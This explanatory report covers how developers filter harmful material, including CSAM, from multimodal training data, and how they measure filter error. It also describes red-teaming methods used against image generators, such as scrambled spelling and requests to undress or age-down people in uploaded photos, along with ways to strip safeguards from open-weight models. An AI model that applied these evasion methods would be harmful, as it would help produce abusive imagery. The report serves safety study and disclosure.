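# Data filtering and feedback-based training for safety in multimodal models

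## What are multimodal models, and where can harmful content be dealt with?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about an uploaded photograph and a program that turns a typed description into a picture. Developers train these systems on very large collections of material, much of it from the web. Material collected from the web includes pornography, gore, hate imagery and sometimes photographs of child abuse. A model trained on such material may reproduce it or recombine it into something new.

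Developers have two main ways to make the model itself safer. Data filtering removes harmful items from the data before the model trains on it. Feedback-based training comes later and uses judgements from people or other models about which outputs are better or safer. Most commercial products then add separate checks around the finished model.

### The kinds of model

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In the classic design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting layer converts those numbers into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4 belong to this family. Any harmful output is text. For example, a user might upload a photograph of laboratory equipment and ask for the next step in making a poison, and the model might provide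 it.

An image generator produces images from text or other images, and a video generator does the same for video clips. A text encoder turns the request into numbers, and a second network changes random noise step by step into a picture that fits the request. The best-known version of this method is called diffusion. Because the output is a picture, it can itself be illegal to possess.

Diffusion models and vision-language models have different histories with data filtering. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) compared the influential models of the time. It listed filters for pornographic and violent images for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, but no safety filter for vision-language models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The paper explained that the vision-language models used smaller, curated sets of images, and that the language model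 inside each had already been trained on text. The extra training only had to connect pictures to words.

That explanation suits models assembled from finished parts, but fewer models are now built that way. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move to "native" designs, in which developers build several kinds of data into the core of the network. Some of these models, such as BAGEL and Emu3.5, both understand and generate images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes a related commercial image model that can also comprehend text, images, audio and video. A developer of such a model has to worry about both the text and the images it produces, and about requests in either form.

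### From data collection to deployment

FLUX.2 is a family of image generators from Black Forest Labs. They are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and change their parameters. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes its safety work stage by stage, so FLUX.2 is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

The first stage is data collection. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* lists data from third parties, labelling services, paid contractors and the company itself, along with usage data and synthetic data. The safety measure available at this stage is data filtering, which relies on two tools. Hash matching compares short digital fingerprints of images with those of known illegal images, so it finds only copies of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that somebody has already identified and verified. To find new images, organisations pair it with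 classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image might be CSAM, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. More generally, a safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text, image or clip breaks a stated policy.

For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that fights online abuse, to remove known CSAM from the training data. It also filtered out several categories of nude and pornographic material, most of which would be legal, because a model can combine features of legal images into an illegal one. For example, a model trained on many images of clothed children and naked adults could generate CSAM even if its training data contained none.

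The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which an image generator learns from the whole collection how pictures relate to their captions. Developers can decide little about safety during this stage, since they have already chosen the data and the components. If they later discover a bad batch of images, the only sure way to remove its influence is to train again without it, at great expense.

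Post-training covers all training after that, including fine-tuning on examples and training on feedback. Black Forest Labs ran several rounds of targeted fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts, both when a user types a request and when a user uploads a photograph to edit. For models that answer in text, the traditional method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A newer aim is to teach safe completion, where the model answers the harmless part of a request and leaves out the harmful part. Much of the feedback is preference data, which consists of pairs of outputs labeled to show which one is better or safer.

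The next stage is testing, particularly red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce forbidden content so that developers can find and fix the faults. An outside firm, Cinder, red-teamed FLUX.2 at early, intermediate and final points in its development and ran the same tests on rival models, using nearly 4,000 prompts in total. Some prompts asked directly for forbidden images. Others used scrambled spelling, or asked the model to undress a clothed person in an uploaded photograph or to make someone look younger. Human labellers judged the results. Because Cinder also tested unfinished versions, FLUX.2's developer could use the results to adjust its fine-tuning. Developers of vision-language models run similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate evaluations for safe completions, vision and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a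 model around its rules.

At deployment, the developer can add an output filter, which is a classifier or monitoring model that checks a finished output before the user sees it. Black Forest Labs runs filters on its own hosted services, watches for patterns of abuse, and may ban offenders. It also supplies filters for its downloadable models, and the licences for the most capable ones require users to run the filters. But someone running a model on a home computer can still delete the filter, and the company acknowledges that it cannot fully withdraw a model once copies have been released.

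A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A separate monitor then examines the input text and images, and later the finished picture. Combining measures so that one catches what another misses is called defence in depth. Developers are adopting this strategy, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025).

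So how a model is released strongly affects which safety measures matter. With an open-weight model, only the measures the developer applied in training are sure to be in the downloaded copy. Even those may not last, because a user can train the model further. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive such tampering.

### What counts as harmful

Most developers' lists of harmful content include sexual content, CSAM, violence, hate and self-harm. For models that can explain things, the lists also include instructions for weapons. These instructions are now a concern for image generators too, because they can write legible text inside a picture. OpenAI tested whether its image models could answer questions about biology and hacking by drawing the answers. The models stayed below the company's thresholds for high risk, but it still applies a biological-risk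 policy to their images.

The lists share a common core but differ beyond it. OpenAI's categories for image generation include political content and a catch-all that covers religious figures. LlavaGuard, a classifier that researchers often use to label images, has no political category but does have categories for animal cruelty and for disasters or emergencies. A news photograph of a flood might therefore violate one list but not the other. In 2024, Li and colleagues observed that the field had no consensus definition of toxic data, and the lists of 2026 show no sign of one.

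Two people who agree on a policy can still disagree about whether a picture violates it, and so can two classifiers. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) had four safety classifiers examine the same 10,000 images from one generator. The strictest flagged 19.3% as unsafe and the most lenient 9.2%, a difference due to the classifiers rather than the generator.

For this reason, Friedrich and colleagues include the judge in their definitions. The contamination rate of a training set is the share of its items that a stated classifier flags as unsafe. If a set has N images and the classifier flags U of them, the rate is p = U / N. The unsafe output rate is the share of a model's outputs that a stated judge flags on a stated set of prompts, so it depends on the judge and the prompts as well as the model. Neither rate has any legal standing. The researchers did not train or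 test on illegal material, and could not lawfully have done so, so their results cannot settle whether a given model produces images that would count as CSAM in court.

### Three quantities that people confuse

The amount of harmful content a safety measure removes can be judged in at least three places: the training data, what the model is able to produce, and what reaches users. A developer can report an excellent number for any one of these while another stays poor.

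An image generator can produce unsafe images even when a filter finds none in its training data. Friedrich and colleagues trained one generator on data from which they had removed every image that the filter LlavaGuard flagged (a contamination rate of 0%). LlavaGuard still flagged 16.6% of the images that the generator produced.

The prompts matter as much as the model here. Nine in ten prompts in that test were adversarial, meaning they were designed to draw forbidden content from the model. On the harmless tenth, the same generator's unsafe output rate was 1.2%. The paper arguably makes a misleading comparison at one point. It describes a 17-fold amplification from the original data, which had a contamination rate of 1.2%, to the model trained on it, which had an unsafe output rate of 20.6%. But this compares ordinary training images with answers to mostly adversarial prompts. On harmless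 prompts, that model's unsafe output rate was 0.9%, which is not an amplification.

The gap between what a model can produce and what users see is just as wide. OpenAI tested the larger system around ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the product's two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% would have given the user an unsafe image. The failure rate was therefore about 1% for the product but roughly 23% for the model inside it, though the second figure is only an estimate because the safeguards can also stop a request before any image exists. The difference was larger for sexual content, where only 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% would have given the user an unsafe image. Blocking provided nearly all of the protection in that category,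 and if OpenAI had published the model for download, people could have run it without the safeguards.

A small percentage can also mean a large number of images. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The test's 1.09% figure can't be applied to that total, because ordinary users rarely write prompts like the ones in the test. But if one image in a million were unsafe and slipped through, that would be 4,000 a week.

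### Recall, precision and a worked example

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A filter can do well on one and badly on the other, and this happens very often when the material is rare.

Take an invented collection of 1 billion images, of which 1.2%, or 12 million, are unsafe. A developer runs a filter with a recall of 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake, is 5%. Both numbers sound respectable. This is what happens to the images:

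| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 11.4 million | 0.6 million | 12 million |
| Harmless | 49.4 million | 938.6 million | 988 million |
| Total | 60.8 million | 939.2 million | 1,000 million |

The filter leaves 600,000 unsafe images in the data. It lowers the true share of unsafe images from 1.2% to about 0.06%, a reduction of roughly 95%. It also removes 49.4 million harmless images, so its precision is about 19% (11.4 million unsafe images out of 60.8 million removed).

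The low precision comes more from the rarity of unsafe images than from flaws in the filter. If p is the share of unsafe images, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, harmless images outnumber unsafe ones so heavily that even a small false positive rate produces more false positives than correct detections. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to about 70%, even if the filter caught no more unsafe images.

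How many errors are acceptable depends on where the filter sits and what it is filtering for. A developer with plenty of images may accept losing 5% of the harmless ones before pretraining, but an output filter with the same error rate would block one in twenty legitimate pictures, and customers would notice. Some leftover nudity among 939 million images may be tolerable, but even one leftover CSAM image is a serious matter because possessing it is a crime in most countries. Most classifiers give a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an image counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to publish such performance figures partly because an organisation that uses someone else's classifier otherwise has little basis for setting the threshold or deciding when a person should review an image.

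The example assumes that the true number of unsafe images is known from the start, but real developers can only estimate it with classifiers. If they measured this collection with the filter's own labels, they would find a contamination rate of 6.1% before filtering, five times the true share, and 0% afterwards, even though 600,000 unsafe images would remain.

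## How is harmful material removed from training data?

Developers usually filter a dataset in several passes, running the quick, reliable checks first. They decide where the data will come from, delete copies of known illegal images, run classifiers over what remains, and check the text and audio that accompany the images. Few companies now publish much about this process, and two image generators from 2022, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, are still among the better documented cases.

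### Choosing the sources

Developers can reduce the need for filtering by avoiding sources of harmful material. The stock-photo company Getty Images sells an image generator that runs on a model from another company, Bria. According to a July 2026 summary by Getty Images, the training set contains 479 million images, all licensed, and nothing from web crawlers, users or other AI models. Each supplier must guarantee by contract that its images include no harmful material. Bria also runs a moderation filter over the images and audits its suppliers.

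Most large developers draw on far more sources. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which takes in images and answers in text, on more than a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the material came from the company's own web crawler, public datasets, business partners, users and other AI models. The training set for FLUX 3, which generates images and video, falls in the same size bands for both. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the company used no crawlers to collect it, but the company acquired data from third parties under confidential agreements, so readers can infer little about where the images first came from.

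Both companies use a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude for copyright reasons. Blocking whole sites works the same way for pornography or gore. This method is fast but crude, because a single decision can remove millions of files, including the harmless ones.

Training images made by other models also need checking. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on images from FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Friedrich and colleagues found that a generator can produce unsafe images even after its developer has filtered the training data. Synthetic data can therefore reintroduce some of the material an earlier filter removed.

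### Matching known illegal images

Hash matching finds copies of known CSAM by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from files. An ordinary file hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the image to a tiny grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. In a 64-bit hash of this kind, a resized copy of a photograph might differ from the original in three bits, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about half. The program reports a match if few enough bits differ.

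Hash matching lets a company search for illegal images without holding any for comparison. Child-protection organisations examine the images and share only the hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation's list held more than 2.7 million unique hashes when Black Forest Labs joined and gained access to it, according to the foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). Comparing these short strings also takes very little computation, so a developer can check billions of files.

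Companies also use classifiers and human reviewers to find new harmful images, which aren't on any list. OpenAI says it compares images and videos uploaded to its consumer products with a database of known hashes and also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. When a classifier flags something, the system temporarily removes it and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal. A training set of a billion images could easily produce more flags than people can review, so a developer may prefer to delete everything the classifier flags.

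### Classifiers and thresholds

A typical image classifier consists of an image encoder and a much smaller network that turns the encoder's output into a score between 0 and 1. Developers remove images that score at or above a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how bad it is to keep an unsafe image compared with losing a harmless one. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that one in ten images with a score of 0.1 is unsafe. Removing the images with that score loses nine harmless images for each unsafe one, which is worthwhile if keeping an unsafe image is at least nine times as bad as losing a harmless one. In general, a threshold of t is right when keeping an unsafe image is (1 − t) / t times as bad, so 0.5 suits mistakes that are equally bad and 0.01 suits a ratio of 99. Classifiers are often poorly calibrated, so in practice developers try several thresholds on images that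 people have labelled. They can also use a lower threshold for the worst categories.

### Judges that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so if the developer later decides to allow nudity in medical images, people have to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. A vision-language model can instead take the policy as text input with each image. LlavaGuard, which Friedrich and colleagues used to filter their training data, works this way.

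LlavaGuard's default policy has nine categories, such as hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty, and a tenth label for images that raise no safety concern. Each of the nine has one list of things an image should not contain and another of things it can contain. The model receives the policy with the image and returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that fits best, and a written reason, in a format that other software can read. A developer in a country where cannabis is legal can move cannabis to the list of allowed content, or declare the whole category of weapons and drugs acceptable.

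Ordinary vision-language models are bad at recognizing unsafe images, at least without further training. For *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) started with Llava-OneVision, which caught only 29% of the unsafe images in their test. They gathered images from a research database and web searches, and people labelled each one. They made extra examples by taking unsafe images, rewriting the policy to allow the relevant category, and changing the correct answer to safe. In other examples they allowed up to three unrelated categories and left the answer unchanged, which should keep the model from learning that any exemption makes an image safe. The finished dataset had only 5,466 examples, including 4,571 for training.

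The larger of the two resulting models had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88% on the test images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, had a recall of 56%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier designed for conversations about images, had a recall below 1%. The test set had similar numbers of safe and unsafe images, so precision would be lower on a web collection in which unsafe images are rare.

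Helff and colleagues also measured how well each model followed changes to the policy. Their policy exception rate (PER) is the share of altered-policy examples that a model gets right. A model can get a perfect PER by labeling every image safe, so they combined PER with balanced accuracy (Acc), the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe images. The combined score is the harmonic mean, 2 × PER × Acc / (PER + Acc), which is low if either measure is low.

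Working backwards from the published scores gives exception rates of about 100% for Llama Guard, about 89% for LlavaGuard and only about 17% for ImageGuard, another specialised classifier. Llama Guard's rate was high only because it called nearly every image safe. ImageGuard had a respectable recall of 83%, but it had learned one policy well and kept flagging images after the policy allowed them.

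This is good evidence that LlavaGuard can detect when a policy allows an entire category. The evidence is weaker for subtler edits, such as permitting nudity in medical diagrams but not in advertisements. The human labels mostly followed the default policy, and Helff and colleagues recommend that future work collect labels under other policies.

Helff and colleagues also ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs that researchers have used for years. It placed 105,000 images in one of the nine categories but rated only 20,000 of them unsafe, or 1.5% of the collection. About 36,000 images were in the category for weapons and drugs, partly because ImageNet has classes for rifles and tanks. LlavaGuard rated 11,000 of those unsafe. An older classifier had flagged over 40,000 images in ImageNet, but Helff and colleagues inspected its choices and found that it could not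 distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

In a sample of LlavaGuard's judgements from several datasets, human reviewers agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the written reasons. The reasons are useful for spotting mistakes, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached its rating. LlavaGuard learned from reasons that another model wrote after being given the correct rating and category.

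### Captions, video and sound

An image generator learns from pairs of pictures and captions, and either can be harmful. A filter that checks only pictures will keep a harmless portrait captioned with a racial slur. Helff and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph labeled "bath tub" that mainly showed explicit nudity, which a filter that checks only captions would miss. A model trained on that photograph could learn to associate an innocent word with a naked body.

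Developers can check captions with lists of forbidden words or with text classifiers. Word lists are quick but imprecise. A rule against "breast" would remove medical diagrams and chicken recipes, while a pornographic picture captioned only with a file number would pass. Using both checks and removing an image-caption pair when either one flags it catches more harmful material but also produces more false positives.

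Filtering video means checking moving pictures and sound. The simplest way to check the pictures is to take still frames at intervals and run an image classifier on each. LlavaGuard's smaller model needs 0.075 seconds per image on one Nvidia A100 processor. A million hours of video, sampled once a second, gives 3.6 billion frames, which would take that processor more than eight years to check, or a thousand such processors about three days. Checking all 24 frames in each second would take the thousand processors about 75 days. A large company can afford three days of processing but would hesitate to pay for 75. However, sampling once a second can miss a shot that lasts half a second. Taking at least one frame from every shot helps, as does using a classifier that needs less computation to choose which clips to check more closely.

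For speech, a developer can produce a transcript and check it like any other text. This misses sounds that are not words, such as screaming, which matters for FLUX 3 because its audio data includes sound effects and background noise as well as speech. It matters less where a model is trained on descriptions instead of the sound itself. GPT-6 Astra learned from its audio and video partly through transcripts, captions and other descriptions, and for that part a text filter checks the same text that the model was trained on. OpenAI and Black Forest Labs both report that they filtered their audio and video for safety, but neither company explains in its summary how often it samples frames or whether it checks sound directly.

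### DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained its image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In a 2022 post, the company explained how it had removed images with graphic violence or sexual content before training. It built its own classifiers for this, reusing a method from GLIDE, an earlier image generator.

For each category, OpenAI staff first wrote a specification of what belonged in it, then collected a few hundred images that fitted and a few hundred that did not. This is a small number for a classifier that has to judge hundreds of millions of images. Labelling more images at random would have been wasteful, because most would have been neither violent nor sexual nor easily mistaken for either. OpenAI instead used two methods of active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to choose the images that people label next.

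One procedure was meant to reduce false positives. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold so low that it flagged nearly every harmful image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and training on them taught the classifier which harmless images it was mistaking for harmful ones. The procedure also meant that labellers saw fewer harmful images. But it could not reveal the harmful images that the classifier missed, since people reviewed only the flagged ones.

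To find harmful images that the classifier repeatedly missed, OpenAI divided the labelled images into parts, trained on all but one part, and tested on the part it had held back. It tested on held-back images because a classifier may get an image right only because it memorised it during training. OpenAI repeated this with different divisions, training hundreds of versions of the classifier. It then searched the unlabelled collection for images similar to the ones repeatedly missed, a technique called nearest-neighbour search, and people labelled the results. With enough processors, a round of active learning took minutes instead of hours or days.

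The search can only start from known mistakes. If the first few hundred examples had contained no drawings, for example, the tests could not have shown that the classifier was missing violent drawings, and the search would have had no such mistakes to start from. The written specification and the choice of early examples therefore matter more than their small size suggests.

Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that if a filter removes too much, the developer can fine-tune the model on more data later, but it is much harder to make a model forget something it has learned.

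OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of the dataset, which would be at least ten million images. According to OpenAI, most of the removed images did not violate its policy, so the violating images that the filters caught made up less than 2.5% of the original data. OpenAI listed the filters as an area for improvement, partly because better ones would let it recover some of the harmless images.

OpenAI tested its filters by training two otherwise identical versions of GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less graphic and explicit material when prompted for it, though OpenAI did not publish how much less. It also showed more gender bias, because the filters had removed more images of women than of men. OpenAI measured this side effect using the captions, although the filters used only the images.

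The same post describes another cleaning step, deduplication, which removed far more data than the safety filters did. Earlier models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly, and OpenAI found that every reproduced image had many near-copies in the training set. Comparing every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI grouped similar images first and compared only within groups. It repeated the grouping five times, because copies separated in one grouping may fall together in another. In a trial, this method found 97% of the duplicates. Deduplication removed nearly a quarter of the dataset, and human judges slightly preferred the images from the resulting model. When OpenAI tried 50,000 prompts from the training data again, the new model reproduced no training images.

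OpenAI removed duplicate images mainly for reasons of originality, copyright and privacy, but doing so also has some value for safety. If a harmful image gets past the filters, the model is more likely to reproduce it when the training set contains many copies.

### Stable Diffusion 2

In the same year, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model trained on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to images with their captions. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* says that explicit pornography was filtered out using a classifier published by the LAION organisation, with a threshold of 0.1. The classifier builds on CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. A Microsoft-hosted page for the next version, 2.1, describes a score of 0.1 as conservative. By the earlier arithmetic, this threshold suits a developer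 who thinks keeping a pornographic image is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, if the scores are well calibrated.

Many users were unhappy with the result. The Decoder, a news site, reported in 2022 on a group called Unstable Diffusion that planned to raise money for a model without such restrictions. One of the group's moderators compared image generators to a paintbrush, which nobody prevents from painting particular subjects. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, replied that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model that combined pornography with images of children. Stability AI could have avoided that combination by removing either kind of picture from the training data, and it removed the pornography.

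Mostaque also pointed out that users could fine-tune the model on pornography themselves. OpenAI had treated the ease of adding data later as a reason to remove more data rather than less. This is an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone can add data to an open-weight model. Filtering can't stop people from making a pornographic model, but they must still find the images and do the extra training.

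Outsiders could also check Stable Diffusion 2's filtering directly, which is rare. Both the collection and the classifier were public, so a researcher could download them, apply the same threshold and count what the filter removed, and with some labelling could estimate how much pornography was left. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that for DALL·E 2, even though OpenAI described its method in far more detail.

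### What developers disclose now

Recent documents are much vaguer. In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI writes that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering" and that safety classifiers help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors. It gives no threshold, error rate or amount removed, although in the same card it reports, to a hundredth of a percentage point, the share of unsafe images that would get past the finished product's safeguards.

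Google's documents are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes filtering pornographic, violent and illegal child-abuse content from text and other kinds of data "on a case-by-case basis", but doesn't specify which cases qualify. The card also lists "conditional pre-training" among the safety measures without explaining it. The term usually means that a developer keeps some undesirable material and labels it, so that the model learns to tell it from the rest. If Google means the same thing, its models may learn from some harmful data by design, which would make it more interesting to know what the filters remove.

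Black Forest Labs is more specific about FLUX.2, naming the Internet Watch Foundation as its partner in removing known CSAM. But its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, does not give the number of matches or the error rates of the other filters.

The company's summary for FLUX 3 is less informative. Black Forest Labs states there that it follows the law and best practices to remove illegal or harmful content through "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering", and links to its *Responsible AI Development Policy* for more. The company last revised that policy in April 2025, fifteen months before it released FLUX 3. The policy mentions the Internet Watch Foundation and the company's own technology for finding unsafe content. In a separate disclosure under a Californian law, from June 2026, the company is no more specific, writing that it takes steps to filter harmful and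 illegal content from its training data.

### The summaries required by the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The summary follows a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The summary is mainly meant to help people defend their rights, especially copyright, but the template includes a question about what the developer did to remove illegal content.

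The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries will include details about how harmful material is removed, but the template requires only a general description. It gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, and companies may leave out trade secrets and specific details of their internal practices. The description only has to cover content that is illegal under EU law, so a developer can give a full answer without mentioning legal pornography or gore, which many safety filters also target.

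The answers give correspondingly little detail. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers, which covers every common method without committing the company to any of them. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including image generators such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It repeats the model card's sentence about pornographic, violent and CSAM content but changes "involves" to "may involve".

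Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company filters out "certain data with known risk" of containing CSAM, which could mean hash matching, excluding suspicious websites, or something else. Microsoft uses company-approved classifiers to remove sensitive images, according to its *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary*. Getty Images' summary explains its safeguards most clearly, perhaps because the main one is a choice of suppliers rather than a technical system that rivals might copy or users might try to evade.

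The summaries include figures for the size of the training data, but these can't show how much a filter removed because the template requires the size after processing. The figures are also reported in very wide bands. The highest band for images is "more than 1 billion", so a company that deleted 1% of its images could report the same band as one that deleted half.

Many models still have no public summary of their training content that researchers can find. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in a January 2026 search. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on the paper's method, has since found 80. It also lists 46 models that, by its preliminary analysis, need a summary but appear to have none. These include the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 and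 several versions of FLUX.2.

The tracker's grades for the summaries are of little use for judging safety filtering. Of the 242 measures in Blankvoort and colleagues' method, only 17 concern the part of the template that covers the removal of illegal content, and that part also covers copyright. FLUX 3 has a B for transparency, although its summary contains only one general sentence on safety filtering.

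### What an outsider can check

The table compares what developers have disclosed about filtering the training data of these models.

| Model | Method disclosed | Numbers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Detailed account of the classifiers | About 5% of the data removed, most of it harmless |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Named public classifier, applied to a public collection | Threshold of 0.1 |
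| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Safety classifiers | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Filters, keywords, hashes and classifiers that "may" apply | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Filtering of pornographic, violent and CSAM content that "may" apply | None |
| FLUX.2 | Hash matching for known CSAM, filters for several other categories | None |
| FLUX 3 | Preprocessing, deduplication and filtering | None |
| Midjourney V8 | Filtering of data with a "known risk" of CSAM | None |
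| Getty Images generator | Licensed sources, moderation filter, supplier audits | 479 million images kept, no figure for removals |

No developer in the table has published a measurement of its filter's recall, which would show how much harmful material stayed in the data. For the newer models, outsiders can confirm only incidental facts, such as Black Forest Labs' membership of the Internet Watch Foundation.

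Testers can examine the finished model, particularly when it is open-weight, but they can't isolate the effect of data filtering. If FLUX.2 fails to produce an abusive image, the cause could be the filtering or the later fine-tuning. Telling them apart would require a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and ideally a second model trained on unfiltered data, as with the pair of GLIDE models that OpenAI compared in 2022.

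Developers have some good reasons to keep details of their filters secret. A published threshold could help someone craft images that evade the filter, and hash lists must be kept from people who would use them to test whether their own images are detectable. Publishing the share of images removed, or a filter's recall on a set of legal test images, seems less likely to cause harm.

Regulators can now request information that AI developers do not publish. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests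 for information*. The office could use such requests to obtain the thresholds, removal counts and test results that companies leave out of their summaries.

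## How much do the filters and labellers get wrong?

Developers rarely publish error rates for their filters, so much of the evidence about images that filters miss comes from public datasets that outsiders can search. The most serious case is LAION-5B, the collection of links and captions that supplied training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION (2024) reports that it ran filters against CSAM before releasing LAION-5B. It also scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely the image was to be unsafe, but left it to users to filter by that score.

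In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the collection with four methods. Microsoft's perceptual hashing tool PhotoDNA and ordinary file hashes find copies of known images. Nearest-neighbour search and classifiers can also find images that were not already known.

The researchers did not view the abuse images. According to IT World Canada, they reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the national reporting hotline, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed those it could. The news site 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The remaining 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms, because the Canadian centre could not check every image.

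The validated images made up about one in 5.8 million of the collection. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they came from many different sources, so blocking a few bad websites would probably not have kept them out. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images certainly possessed CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

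LAION withdrew the collection and spent eight months cleaning it. In early 2023, it had computed file hashes of the original images to detect anyone swapping the picture behind a link. It could therefore compare those hashes with lists of known abuse images without opening any links.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
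| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all. The Internet Watch Foundation's hashes alone would have found fewer than 1% of these, partly because it works to get the images it lists taken off the web. A developer that reports using one organisation's list, as Black Forest Labs does for FLUX.2, may therefore be missing images that another organisation knows about.

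LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to CSAM that its partners knew of. It points out that many of the links were probably dead, so the number that still led to an illegal image was likely much lower. But file hashes match only exact copies, so this method would have missed resized or recompressed versions of known images. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, and at least 1,400 of them matched nothing in LAION's records. The count also leaves out any image that nobody had yet identified, so it is better read as the number of exact matches than as an upper bound.

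The safety classifier had scored most of the known abuse images as unsafe, but they were still in the collection because LAION had not deleted them. According to LAION, the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 and none scored below 0.95, although its own log of the work records 92 of Thiel's images with lower scores. Stability AI's threshold of 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2 would have excluded nearly all of the known images. Nobody knows whether it would have excluded as many of the abuse images that are not on any list, since their scores may have been quite different.

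LAION released the cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the first, it also removed 65 million entries whose images scored above 0.95 and whose text contained suspicious keywords. For the second, it removed all 176 million entries that scored above 0.45, to eliminate most pornography. Even the first version lost about 29,000 entries for every link that matched a hash.

Deleting tens of millions of harmless links also made the links to suspected child abuse harder to pick out. Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can update it by comparing it with the new version and deleting whatever is missing there. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 matches, that comparison would have produced a list of links to suspected child abuse.

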